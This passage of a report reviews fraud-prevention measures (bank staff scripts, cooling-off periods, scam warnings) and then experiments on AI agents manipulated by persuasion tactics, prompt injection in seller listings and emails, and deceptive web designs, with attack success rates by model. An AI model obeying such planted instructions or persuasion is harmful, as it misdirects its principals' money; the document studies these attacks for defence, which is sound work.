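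That is about £4,900 per call in 2025, and one arrest for roughly every 88 calls. When the total had just passed £100 million, Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, put the average at £6,077 per call, and police had made about one arrest for every 25 calls. The fall in arrests per call could mean that staff now call about less certain cases, or that fewer scammers come near the branch. The roofers waiting in their van were unusually easy to catch. For most customers, the benefit is talking to a real police officer before they lose the money, especially if the scammer is pretending to be one.

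These figures have no comparison group, and "prevented" has the same limits here as "saved" does in the BankSafe trial. The scheme also depends on customers coming to a branch. The British consumer group Which? put the amount prevented in 2023 at £54.7 million in *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, and observed that work to extend the scheme to telephone banking seemed to have stalled.

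Police can also share information with banks. In 2025, they sent payment firms 741 notices about customers whose circumstances made them more vulnerable to fraud. Staff who receive such a notice don't have to rely on what the customer tells them.

### Shop staff and gift cards

Scammers who want to avoid banks often ask for gift cards, which victims can buy at a supermarket or pharmacy before reading out the numbers over the phone. Americans reported losing $233 million this way in 2021. Unlike a teller, a cashier has no record of the customer's usual spending, although some pharmacy staff know their older customers well.

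AARP found that shop employees had warned one in four people who were buying gift cards because of a scam. It cited research in which potential victims avoided losing money more than half the time when a third party intervened. On this basis, it projected that training shop staff could save tens of millions of dollars a year, and it launched a 15-minute course with Walgreens and Best Buy.

The arithmetic is plausible. If warnings stop half of the purchases they are given for, and shops double the share of victims they warn from 25 to 50 percent, the share of attempted purchases that go through would fall from 87.5 to 75 percent. That would cut losses by a seventh, or about $33 million a year. But the research on third parties covers many kinds of intervention, including those by people who know the victim or can block a payment. A stranger at a till may be less persuasive. Some of the people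 who stopped after a warning may also have already had doubts, so the warning may have been only part of the reason they stopped.

### How scammers prepare victims for the questions

Scammers know that staff ask questions, so they supply the answers in advance. AARP reports that a man posing as a bank's fraud investigator told Hubelbank, a 73-year-old teacher in Boston, that she would "need to lie a little to the bank" about why she was withdrawing money. Which? (2020) describes a caller posing as the tax authority who told a customer of Lloyds, a British bank, to say she was loading a prepaid card for a long holiday. Another Lloyds customer told branch staff that she didn't want all her savings in one place, then transferred £30,000 to criminals.

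Lloyds says its staff followed the Banking Protocol in that last case and had no reason for concern, but the customer says nobody asked her anything. When she tried to move more money the next day, staff blocked the payment and sat down with her, and the scam quickly came to light. The same branch dealt with the same customer on both days and got opposite results, which suggests that how staff carry out a script matters a great deal.

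Some scammers also turn the victim against the staff, as Heitin's did. In a case from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, a caller posing as a police officer told Nadia that employees at her branch were stealing from customers. She then made four transfers of £25,000 at the branch over four days.

The best figures on how often victims mislead their bank come from *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms. It examined 60 romance frauds at six firms and found that victims gave misleading explanations in 42 percent of them. One victim supplied fabricated documents. The cases show how questioning fails, but they can't show how often, because all 60 victims lost money and the sample leaves out customers who told the truth and stopped in time.

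Banks were at fault in some of these failures. One customer made 15 international payments totalling £190,000 through a branch, supposedly to buy property. Staff did not ask for documents or question why the money was going to several accounts in different names. Another firm relied heavily on standard scripts in its app's chat service and had poor outcomes in nearly all the cases the FCA reviewed. Fixed questions are the easiest to prepare for, because a scammer can learn them from one victim and coach the next.

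Banks may also have a reason to use scripts that don't work. In the holiday story case, the ombudsman thought Lloyds' script was meant at least as much to limit the bank's liability as to protect the customer. Britain's reimbursement rule has since made it harder for banks to avoid paying, although ignoring a clear warning can still count against a customer's claim. To stop a payment, staff have to listen to the customer's answers, which they don't need to do just to prove that the bank gave a warning.

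### "Breaking the spell"

British firms use the phrase "breaking the spell" for persuading a customer who trusts a scammer that the scammer's story is false. Santander UK has a team with that name, which takes cases from branches and from the bank's payment monitoring. According to The Independent's *Team breaking scams ‘spell’ stops £3.5m going to criminals* (2025), the team stopped £3.5 million from reaching criminals in the first half of 2025.

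Michelle Pilsworth, who leads the bank's work on fraud and customer experience, says some customers have doubts by the time the team calls and tell staff they have "had time to think." The first call and a short wait have already done much to change their minds. Others need days, weeks or even months. Staff let them tell the whole story and listen for something that doesn't fit, such as a partner who arranged to meet them and never turned up. Because scammers try to win victims back, some customers change their phone number.

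The FCA found similar methods at other firms. One employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams to compare with their own situation. When the employee called back later, the customer suspected fraud. Others helped customers search for the supposed partner's photograph online. One firm called a single victim 11 times over six weeks. At another, nothing worked, and the firm eventually closed the account. This ended the firm's part in the fraud, but the customer could still open an account elsewhere.

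No study compares customers who received this kind of help with similar customers who did not. The successful cases still suggest why it works better than reading out a warning. Customers point out the contradiction themselves, so they don't have to trust the bank over the scammer to believe it.

### When the answer is sincere but false

A coached customer believes the scammer but knowingly lies to the bank. Scammers coach customers to lie because the true story would often expose the scam. A teller who hears that a sheriff wants $15,000 fed into a cryptocurrency machine needs little more information to recognize the fraud. A deceived AI agent that just repeats the attacker's story could therefore provide more useful evidence than a coached customer.

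However, an honest answer helps only if the listener recognises it as a sign of fraud. One customer in the FCA's review told staff about sending cryptocurrency to Iraq because a partner in the military could accept nothing else. Staff saw screenshots of the conversations and still approved the payment. An attacker targeting an AI agent can also use an ordinary story, such as a supplier's new bank details, or instruct the agent to give a false reason.

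Some parts of a teller script are meant to inform the victim and others inform the bank, and the two kinds depend on the victim's answers to different degrees.

| Part of the script | Whom it informs | If the answers are sincere but false |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for nerves or evasion | The bank | Fails, because there is no lie to detect |
| Asking what the payment is for | The bank | Works if staff recognise the story as a known scam |
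| Explaining how such scams work | The victim | Works if the victim accepts the explanation |
| Asking questions that expose a contradiction | Both | Works if the story contains one |
| Comparing the payment with past activity | The bank | Works, unless the payment looks ordinary |
| Asking for documents | The bank | Works if staff verify them with someone other than the customer |
| Calling the police or the supposed payee | Both | Works if staff find the number themselves |

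The most reliable steps use facts from outside the conversation. Even if the woman in Ohio had sincerely insisted that there was a warrant for her arrest, the police could have told her there was none. Similarly, a reviewer can check a deceived agent's invoice against the supplier's records.

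## Experiments on cooling-off periods, emotion and scam warnings

A cooling-off period gives customers only time, unlike a teller or a police officer, who can tell them facts they don't know. The best-studied example is the American right to cancel a door-to-door sale within three business days, which the Federal Trade Commission introduced in the 1970s.

### The three-day right to cancel

Supporters of the rule wanted to protect people from high-pressure selling. Witnesses told the Commission about a salesman who told a poorly educated widow that a set of encyclopaedias was her children's "ticket to college." Buyers at home cannot walk out as they could from a shop, may feel they should be polite to a guest, and before the internet had no easy way to compare prices. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) explains the theory that the sales talk would lose its effect once buyers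 had time to reflect.

To find out how often customers cancel purchases, Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses in 2010. Only 200 answered questions, mostly home improvement contractors, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of their right to cancel. Thirty-five percent of the 155 said that no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported cancellation rates of 10 percent or more. Sovern also describes an earlier survey of dealers in Connecticut, which gave buyers one day to cancel in the 1960s. Only seven dealers said that any customer had used the right.

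The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggests that sellers may offer better deals because they know customers can back out, which would protect even people who never cancel. Buyers may also cancel rarely because most are satisfied. In a 1981 survey for the Commission, none of the people who had bought something at home, at work or at a "product party" had used the rule, and 78 percent were very satisfied. However, about 82 percent had not received their goods until the three days were over, so they had little chance to find anything wrong in time.

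Figures from Michigan are more worrying, because they concern buyers who were unhappy enough to complain. The state already had a cooling-off law when its consumer council told the Commission about 68 complaints over door-to-door sales. Only seven of the complaints involved a buyer who had asked the seller to cancel within three business days.

Some buyers don't know they can cancel. Among businesses that gave only written notice, 53 percent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those that also told customers in person. Sovern thinks a spoken notice reaches people who don't read contracts and makes cancelling seem acceptable. One seller admitted not mentioning the right so that customers wouldn't think of cancelling. The businesses chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even among those that told customers in person, only 14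 percent had a cancellation rate of at least 5 percent.

More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. But it only works if the seller obeys the law, and a scammer will not give the money back. To protect people from scams, the wait has to come before the payment, and the bank has to enforce it.

### Why people stick with a bad purchase

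Waiting can strengthen a decision as well as weaken it. Sovern cites an experiment in which researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a candy bar, then offered to exchange it for the other item. About 90 percent of each group kept what they had. This is the endowment effect, in which people value something more because it is theirs. The effect can begin before the item arrives. People who have made a choice also tend to dismiss evidence that they chose badly.

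A right to cancel may even encourage people to sign. Buyers tell themselves they can back out later, and then never do. If a customer reasons the same way about a bank's 24-hour hold, the hold could make them less careful when they order the payment.

Inertia matters less if the customer has to act for the purchase to go ahead. *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, by Harrison, summarises research at Deakin University in Australia, which found that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Under Singapore's "cognitive break", by contrast, the bank sends the money unless the customer cancels. A bank could instead drop the payment unless the customer confirmed it the next day, which would help customers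 who have doubts but do not act on them.

### Excitement, frustration and the wish to buy

Some experimental evidence supports the theory that people decide badly in a "hot" state. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Participants played a computer game in which they won or avoided losing money by pressing a key while a star was on the screen.

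The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three rigged versions of the game. To create excitement, they had players lose about $5 and then win it back in small amounts, with sounds such as clapping. To create frustration, they had players win about $5 and then lose it gradually, with booing and buzzers. A calm version involved little or no money and no sounds. After each of eight rounds, players looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the Federal Trade Commission had found misleading, such as one for a product that supposedly saved fuel. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they believed a claim in it and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter.

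Excited and frustrated players were both more eager to buy than calm ones, but they were no more likely to believe the advertisements. A wait might therefore undo the desire for a product rather than a false belief about it.

Stanford News' early account, *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, reported the effect only in older adults, but the final paper found no significant difference in the effect between the age groups. An effect can be statistically clear in one group and unclear in another even when the groups hardly differ, especially when both are small. Older people were keener to buy in all three versions of the game, but this gap was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in mental speed.

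The main results cover only people whose feelings changed as intended, which was 52 to 59 percent of those in the excitement and frustration groups. That left 20 to 26 people in each combination of age and mood. When Kircanski and colleagues included everyone, the effect was weaker, which they take as a sign that emotion caused it. But selecting people by their reaction loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who react strongly to a game may also be easier to tempt with an advertisement. The researchers compared people who reacted as intended with those who didn't, and found no differences in the traits they had measured beforehand.

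Feelings also faded quickly in the experiment, where the whole session took about 35 minutes. Across the whole excitement group, excitement was 0.69 points above its starting level in the first half and 0.14 points below it in the second, even though the game continued. Frustration fell from 0.64 to 0.37 points above its starting level. However, a game with a few dollars at stake is a mild provocation.

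### The missing experiment on delay

Kircanski and colleagues advise people to put off big purchases until the next day, but they did not test whether this works. Neither they, nor Sovern, nor the researchers who have run trials of scam warnings made some people wait before a fraudulent payment while letting others pay at once. The case for using cooling-off periods against scams therefore rests on the inference that, because emotion makes people keener to buy and emotion fades, a wait ought to make them less keen.

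*The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* cites experiments in which a time limit in a fraudulent message made college students more likely to respond. This suggests that removing the deadline would help, but a bank doesn't remove it by holding a payment. The scammer can keep insisting that the money is due today, and the victim may become more anxious during the hold.

*The Psychology of Scams*, a Which? study based on 20 interviews, describes Susan, 64, who received a message from someone posing as her daughter and claiming to need about £2,200 to repay an overdue loan. Susan was caring for her dying father, and her sister and her partner had argued the night before. She wondered what the money was for, decided she couldn't go into it, and paid. A day's wait might have given her time to speak to her daughter, but it would not have ended her stress, which came mostly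 from her family's troubles and not from the scammer.

Lyla, 41, had far longer to decide. A scammer who had hacked her sister's phone number asked her several times over a week or two whether she wanted to invest. Lyla was working 12-hour shifts and kept forgetting to call her sister. She sent £3,000. She had plenty of time to cool off, but she needed to know that the person asking wasn't her sister, and she found that out only when she saw her sister in person some weeks later.

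Victims in a large AARP survey also reported an average of 4.0 stressful events in their lives, compared with 1.9 for people who had not lost money (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022, *A Moment's Notice*). Victims may search their memories harder for an explanation, so the true difference could be smaller.

In a better test, people would shop in a simulated market, and some would have to wait a day before paying. The seller would contact half of those who wait. Researchers could also tell some of them a relevant fact during the wait and tell the others nothing. This would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of what people learn while they wait.

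### Warnings by phone, letter and online message

Researchers have tested warnings much more thoroughly than delays. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a 2003 trial by AARP's foundation, whose volunteers phoned 119 people named on call lists that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. The volunteers warned some of them about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television shows. Within five days, another caller tried to sell both groups something fraudulent, and the people who had been warned were significantly less likely to go along with it.

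Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested the idea again with 895 past fraud victims and a longer gap between the warning and the scam attempt. Volunteers warned one group about the type of scam the researchers would later imitate, warned another about a different type, and asked a third about television. Two or four weeks later, a caller told them they qualified for a federal grant and offered to help with the application for a $279 fee. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* explains that the caller asked them only to accept a package with information and an invoice, so agreeing did not mean they would have paid.

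Both warnings reduced the share of people who accepted without hesitation. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, although it mainly led people to accept sceptically rather than eagerly. This warning may have lasted longer because people forget the details of a particular scam sooner than they lose a general sense of caution. The difference could also be due to chance, because dividing people by both warning and delay makes the groups smaller.

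The strongest evidence comes from real payments. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, randomly divided the addresses of older people who had already paid mail scammers into three groups. The first group received a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service saying that they had sent money to a scam, might face more scams, and could learn to recognise them. The second received the same letter and then five more mailings, two weeks apart. The third received nothing.

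For four months, inspectors checked the return addresses on intercepted mail from victims to scammers. Compared with sending nothing, the single letter reduced the rate of repeat victimisation by 8.6 percent, and the series reduced it by 22.4 percent. The series may have had a larger effect because of the repetition or the extra information. The trial would miss anyone who stopped answering mail scams but paid a scammer by phone.

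The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* describes a much bigger change in Australia, where risky transfers fell by 75 percent after the country's consumer regulator sent letters, worded in several ways, to potential fraud victims. The summary mentions no comparison group, and some of the fall would probably have happened without the letters, because people also stop paying scammers when they run out of money or realise what is happening. The results did not clearly show which wording worked best.

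By contrast, Jensen and colleagues found no significant effect from a mass message. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn customers over 40 never to reveal log-in codes to callers. The researchers compared fraud among customers above and below that age in the six months before and after, using data on 247 victims and a sample of 1,200 other customers. The message dealt with the most common type of fraud in the data, yet the share of victims among the over-40s rose afterwards. If criminals had begun targeting older customers around then, that could have hidden a benefit from the message.

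Still, there are good reasons to expect a mass message to do less than a phone call or a personal letter. Many customers may never have read it. The American letters told people about a payment they had made, which made them harder to dismiss as meant for someone else. A fraud expert at the bank also thought it odd for a bank to tell customers not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

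### How long people remember

Burke, Kieffer, Mottola and Perez-Arce invited 2,600 members of an American internet panel to a trial of very short lessons. Some people watched a video about investment fraud, some read a text and some received no lesson. They then considered three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the paper, notes that few researchers had tested whether teaching makes people less susceptible.

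In the 2022 version, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, people who had received either lesson showed less interest in the fraudulent investments. The effect weakened over time, but it lasted at least six months if the researchers sent a reminder after three months. Participants had no money at stake and no salesman pressuring them, so the lesson might protect them less in a real fraud.

The effects of other financial teaching fade in the same way. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 168 results by Fernandes and colleagues, in which one hour of teaching had as much effect right afterwards as 12 hours had ten months later. After 20 months, even long courses had almost no effect on behaviour. A later review of experiments found slower decay, but little sign that the benefits last. An annual fraud lesson would therefore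 leave people poorly protected for much of the year.

### Whether warnings make people reject honest offers

Someone who refuses every offer will never fall for a scam, so a trial that includes only scams cannot show whether participants used good judgement or were simply suspicious of everyone. The callers in the 2003 and 2014 trials made no honest offers.

Byrne and colleagues did include honest messages in their study of 780 small-business owners in Nigeria who used a digital marketplace for farm produce. Some owners took lessons on fraud, the longest of which lasted 25 minutes and included worked examples. Immediately afterwards, all the owners judged whether 20 fictional messages were genuine. The lessons did not significantly improve judgement of either the genuine or the fraudulent messages, although the study could have missed a small benefit. Owners who took lessons did become more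 confident in their answers, and four weeks later they still knew more about the signs of fraud than those who had taken none.

The added confidence could be harmful if it makes people careless, but it also had a benefit. Owners who took the lessons trusted digital finance more and were more likely to say they would use it. In a Kenyan study by Kubilay and colleagues (2023), which Byrne and colleagues describe, teaching made people more sceptical of both fraudulent and honest messages but no better at spotting fraud.

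Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate skill from suspicion:

d′ = z(share of scams refused) − z(share of honest offers refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people refuse 40 percent of scams and 5 percent of honest offers before a lesson, and 50 and 8 percent after it. d′ is about 1.4 both times, so they refuse more scams after the lesson because they have become more suspicious, not because they are better at telling scams from honest offers.

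That can do more harm than good when scams are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 offers are scams, the lesson stops one more scam and makes people turn down about 30 more honest offers. The lesson is worth having only if a scam does more than 30 times as much harm as a lost honest offer. This might be true when someone's life savings are at stake, but probably not for a £20 purchase. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that starts refusing genuine invoices.

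### Information at the moment of payment

People don't have to remember a warning that appears just before they pay, but it reaches them when they are most convinced by the scam. In interviews for *Mental States*, 53 percent of scam victims said the payment platform had shown them a warning. Thirty-five percent skipped it. Others wondered why it had appeared, and either explained it away as a general notice or a system fault, or asked the scammer about it. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* argues that a warning works only if people think it through, and someone in a hurry to pay has little reason to do that.

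More specific warnings might be harder to dismiss. A team from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin planned to test this on 3,000 people using a simulated banking app. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) registers the design but contains no results. Just before confirming each payment, one group would see general advice on fraud, another would see advice about the particular scam in the scenario, a third would see a striking visual warning with little text, and a fourth would see no warning. The team planned to count honest and fraudulent payments separately, which would show whether any warning merely puts people off paying.

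The design could also show what people need from a late warning. If the visual warning worked as well as the specific advice, they would mainly need something to get their attention. If only the specific advice worked, they would need the information in it, which an AI agent could use too.

Waiting for emotion to fade has the least direct evidence. Phone warnings, letters and lessons rely on memory, so people need reminders. Results from the Nigerian lessons suggest that a few worked examples are too little practice to build skill. Victims don't have to remember a warning or calm down to use a fact they learn during the scam, but they do have to believe it. Lyla believed her sister, who knew that she had never sent the messages.

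## Experiments on whether AI agents fall for human persuasion

People find it harder to refuse a request that comes from an expert, carries a deadline or follows a smaller favour they have already granted. The psychologist Robert Cialdini calls these effects authority, scarcity and commitment, three of his seven principles of persuasion. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025).

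Researchers asked a model for two things it would usually refuse: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to make a restricted substance. For each principle of persuasion, they wrote a pair of requests that differed only in whether they used it. In the authority test, for example, the user claimed in one request that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help, and in the other that the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33 percent of the time without persuasion and 72 percent of the time with it.

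Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three newer models from different companies. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers dropped the insult and asked about six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent.

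The table gives compliance without and with each technique. The figures for GPT-4o mini are for the insult only.

| Principle | Technique | GPT-4o mini | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert backs or makes the request | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model first grants a milder request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
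| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Others often do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The request comes from family | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Every principle raised compliance in every one of the newer models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The average effect was 16 percentage points, down from 39 in the first study, but better models may not explain all of the difference. Models produce insults more readily than drug recipes, and the wording of the techniques also changed. In the first scarcity test, the user gave the model 60 seconds to help, while in the second, a technical notice implied that the system was about to restart. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the results depend so much on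 wording.

They also chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but persuasion may have much less effect on requests that a model always refuses.

The researchers conclude that the weakness lies deeper than a model's explicit reasoning, since persuasion still worked on models that reason. But they tested all three models only with reasoning switched on, so the results can't show how much reasoning helped. It seems to have helped sometimes. In the flattery test, for example, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to win it over.

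Nobody knows exactly why these techniques work on a model. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and help their relatives, and that later training rewards polite, cooperative answers. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that models obviously have no lived or shared experience. Even so, the newer models were far more likely to help when the person asking was "your sister" than when she was a stranger. Scammers also exploit family ties when they pose as a victim's daughter.

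In both studies, though, the pressure came from the user, who wanted something the developer had forbidden, whereas someone attacking an agent is usually an outsider who wants the agent to harm its principal. The persuaders also followed fixed scripts, so they could not change their approach after a refusal. The studies are good evidence that social cues change what models do, but they can't show how often an attacker could use those cues to take money.

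### Buying agents and dishonest sellers

Microsoft researchers came closer to that situation in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. Each buying agent had to find a restaurant or building contractor that met a customer's requirements at the lowest price. One customer wanted crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searched a directory, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid.

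The researchers scored each purchase by how much it benefited the customer:

U = V × F − P

P is the price paid, and V is what the purchase is worth to the customer if it meets every requirement, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant with the required seating and music leaves the customer $12 better off. If the restaurant has no music, the customer loses $10.

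Some businesses then put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, adding text that looked like system instructions to choose their business. A stronger version imitated an emergency alert about the competition. The claims stayed the same throughout, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

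Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt to manipulate it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although the emergency alert had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models to the dishonest business. Fake awards and invented reviews also led the two small models to pay dishonest sellers more.

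Every model, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1, one of the least affected, still chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore win customers without lying by answering faster than its competitors, whatever it charged.

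A fixed wait might help here because the software could collect several offers and present them at once, a benefit unrelated to emotion. When the researchers listed three identical businesses together in search results, the stronger models chose each about equally often, so they may compare offers more fairly when they see them together. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4.

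Sellers also did not learn which lies worked, and buyers did not learn which sellers had cheated them. Both could learn in a real market, so the experiment doesn't show which side would gain the advantage over time.

### Web pages designed to mislead

Websites can manipulate visitors through layout as well as words. A deceptive design, or "dark pattern", steers people into a choice they did not intend, for example by adding an item to their cart or preselecting an expensive option. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites research that found such designs on 11 percent of shopping sites. Dark patterns are useful for comparing people with agents because researchers can give both the same page and task.

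*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested deceptive web designs on AI agents and on 200 people who were used to navigating websites and had not been warned about the designs. The designs worked on people 31.0 percent of the time in tasks generated for the experiment and 33.4 percent in tasks taken from the web. They worked on agents more than 70 percent of the time in both. They worked more often on larger models and on models that reasoned more.

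*SusBench* (2025) found almost no gap between humans and AI agents in avoiding deceptive designs. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5 percent of the designs, while the five agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 percent. The best agent used GPT-5.

People failed about a third of the time in both experiments, so the results conflict mainly on the agents. The two teams tested different agents on different designs, and either difference could explain the conflict. The human failure rate in *SusBench* is also a rough estimate because so few people were tested.

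*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) suggests why more capable agents might do worse. Two agents that completed most of their tasks were also the most susceptible, while those that completed the fewest seemed the least. Obstacles that an agent must deal with before continuing, such as pop-ups, worked 52.2 percent of the time across all the agents, and designs based on social engineering worked 47.9 percent of the time. A capable agent may accept whatever a pop-up proposes because that is the quickest way to finish the task, while a weak one may get stuck before it can do any harm.

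*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people and agents fall for many of the same designs but for different reasons. People click out of habit or because a demand seems normal. Agents focus on completing the task, and when they avoid a trap, it is often only because the shortest route happens to miss it. People had the clearest advantage after something had gone wrong. When a page slipped an extra item into the cart, 70 percent of participants noticed and removed it. This supports Schneier's "interruption reflex" better than his own anecdotes do, although it involves a visible mistake rather than a clever lie.

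All of these experiments used fixed traps. A website owner who could watch agents fail and adjust the page accordingly would presumably trap more of them.

### The email that worked half the time

The office email that OpenAI describes succeeded in 50 percent of tests. The user had asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might mention a new employee process. The attacker's email was about such a process, so following it looked like part of the task. An agent with a narrower request, such as finding the time of a meeting, would have had less reason to comply.

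The 50 percent is also the success rate of an attack that outside security researchers had already developed and reported, not an average for malicious emails. OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Still, an attacker whose email works half the time doesn't need to adjust it further. They can send the same text to many people and expect a large share of the agents that read it under similar conditions to obey.

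### Success rates in newer models

Prompt injection results depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. VentureBeat gives figures for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model to describe what it can do and how it performed in safety tests.

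| Model and setting | Success on the first try | Success within many tries |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding in a restricted environment | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| The same, with added safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |

If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, about 99 percent of attackers would have succeeded within 100 tries. Only 63 percent did, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks however often the attacker repeated them. But 63 percent is still a high failure rate for an agent that can spend money. Attacks on competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, succeeded up to 92 percent of the time.

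Opus 4.6 was far more vulnerable when it worked through a screen than when it was coding. This matters for payments because an agent that shops or banks through ordinary websites has to read pages that strangers wrote. A company that quoted only the coding result would mislead people about how safe the model is with a credit card.

Anthropic's models have improved since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites an attack success rate of 0.41 percent against Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and 2.09 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. These attacks were adaptive, with 200 attempts in each scenario and an attacker who could change the message after failures, so they were a harder test than the fixed attacks in the persuasion and marketplace experiments.

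OpenAI's results show a similar gap between settings. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive in outside material. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35.

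Attacks on the earlier GPT-5.6 also succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through the chat itself, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). NeuralTrust, a security company, says the Sol version scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 on attacks through function calls, the commands an agent uses to run other software. These are average scores, so they don't show what would happen if one attacker kept trying.

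Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be very hard to attack successfully. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against that model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to advertise that it found one. But its benchmark uses longer and more realistic jobs than many others, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and its attacks imitate ones seen in practice. A perfect score on simpler tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks during a full day of office work.

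Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November 2026, so the rates for their current models may be lower. But most of these tests measure how models respond to planted instructions, not to drawn-out scams like those He and colleagues used, which sometimes worked even on the strongest models.

### Whether models are more gullible than people

The essay on Schneier on Security gives flattery, groupthink and false urgency as examples of how models are "far more gullible than people". Meincke and colleagues confirm that all three increase compliance, but in the newer models flattery raised it by only seven points and urgency by nine, while claims about what other people do raised it by 19. Nobody put the same requests to human participants, so these results can't show that models are more gullible than people.

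The deceptive-design experiments did include people, with mixed results. Agents were more than twice as easy to mislead as people in *DECEPTICON* and about as easy in *SusBench*. Calling agents "far more gullible" is therefore too strong as a generalization, even about the models of 2025. The description is also hard to apply to the best models of 2026 when they do ordinary tasks. Schneier compares each action by an agent to a coin flip, but about 97 percent of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol failed.

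Newer models have generally resisted prompt injection better than older ones, and the strongest buying agents ignored lies that misled weaker ones. These results point towards OpenAI's view that the best models will outdo people at resisting manipulation. The main counterexample is the deceptive designs, against which more capable agents often did worse. Greater ability seems to help a model recognise a suspicious message, but also to continue through a misleading page to complete its task.

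To test OpenAI's prediction properly, researchers would have to give experienced office workers and the latest agents the same inbox, with malicious emails hidden among genuine ones, and let the attackers revise their emails for each group. They would also need to count how many genuine requests each refused.

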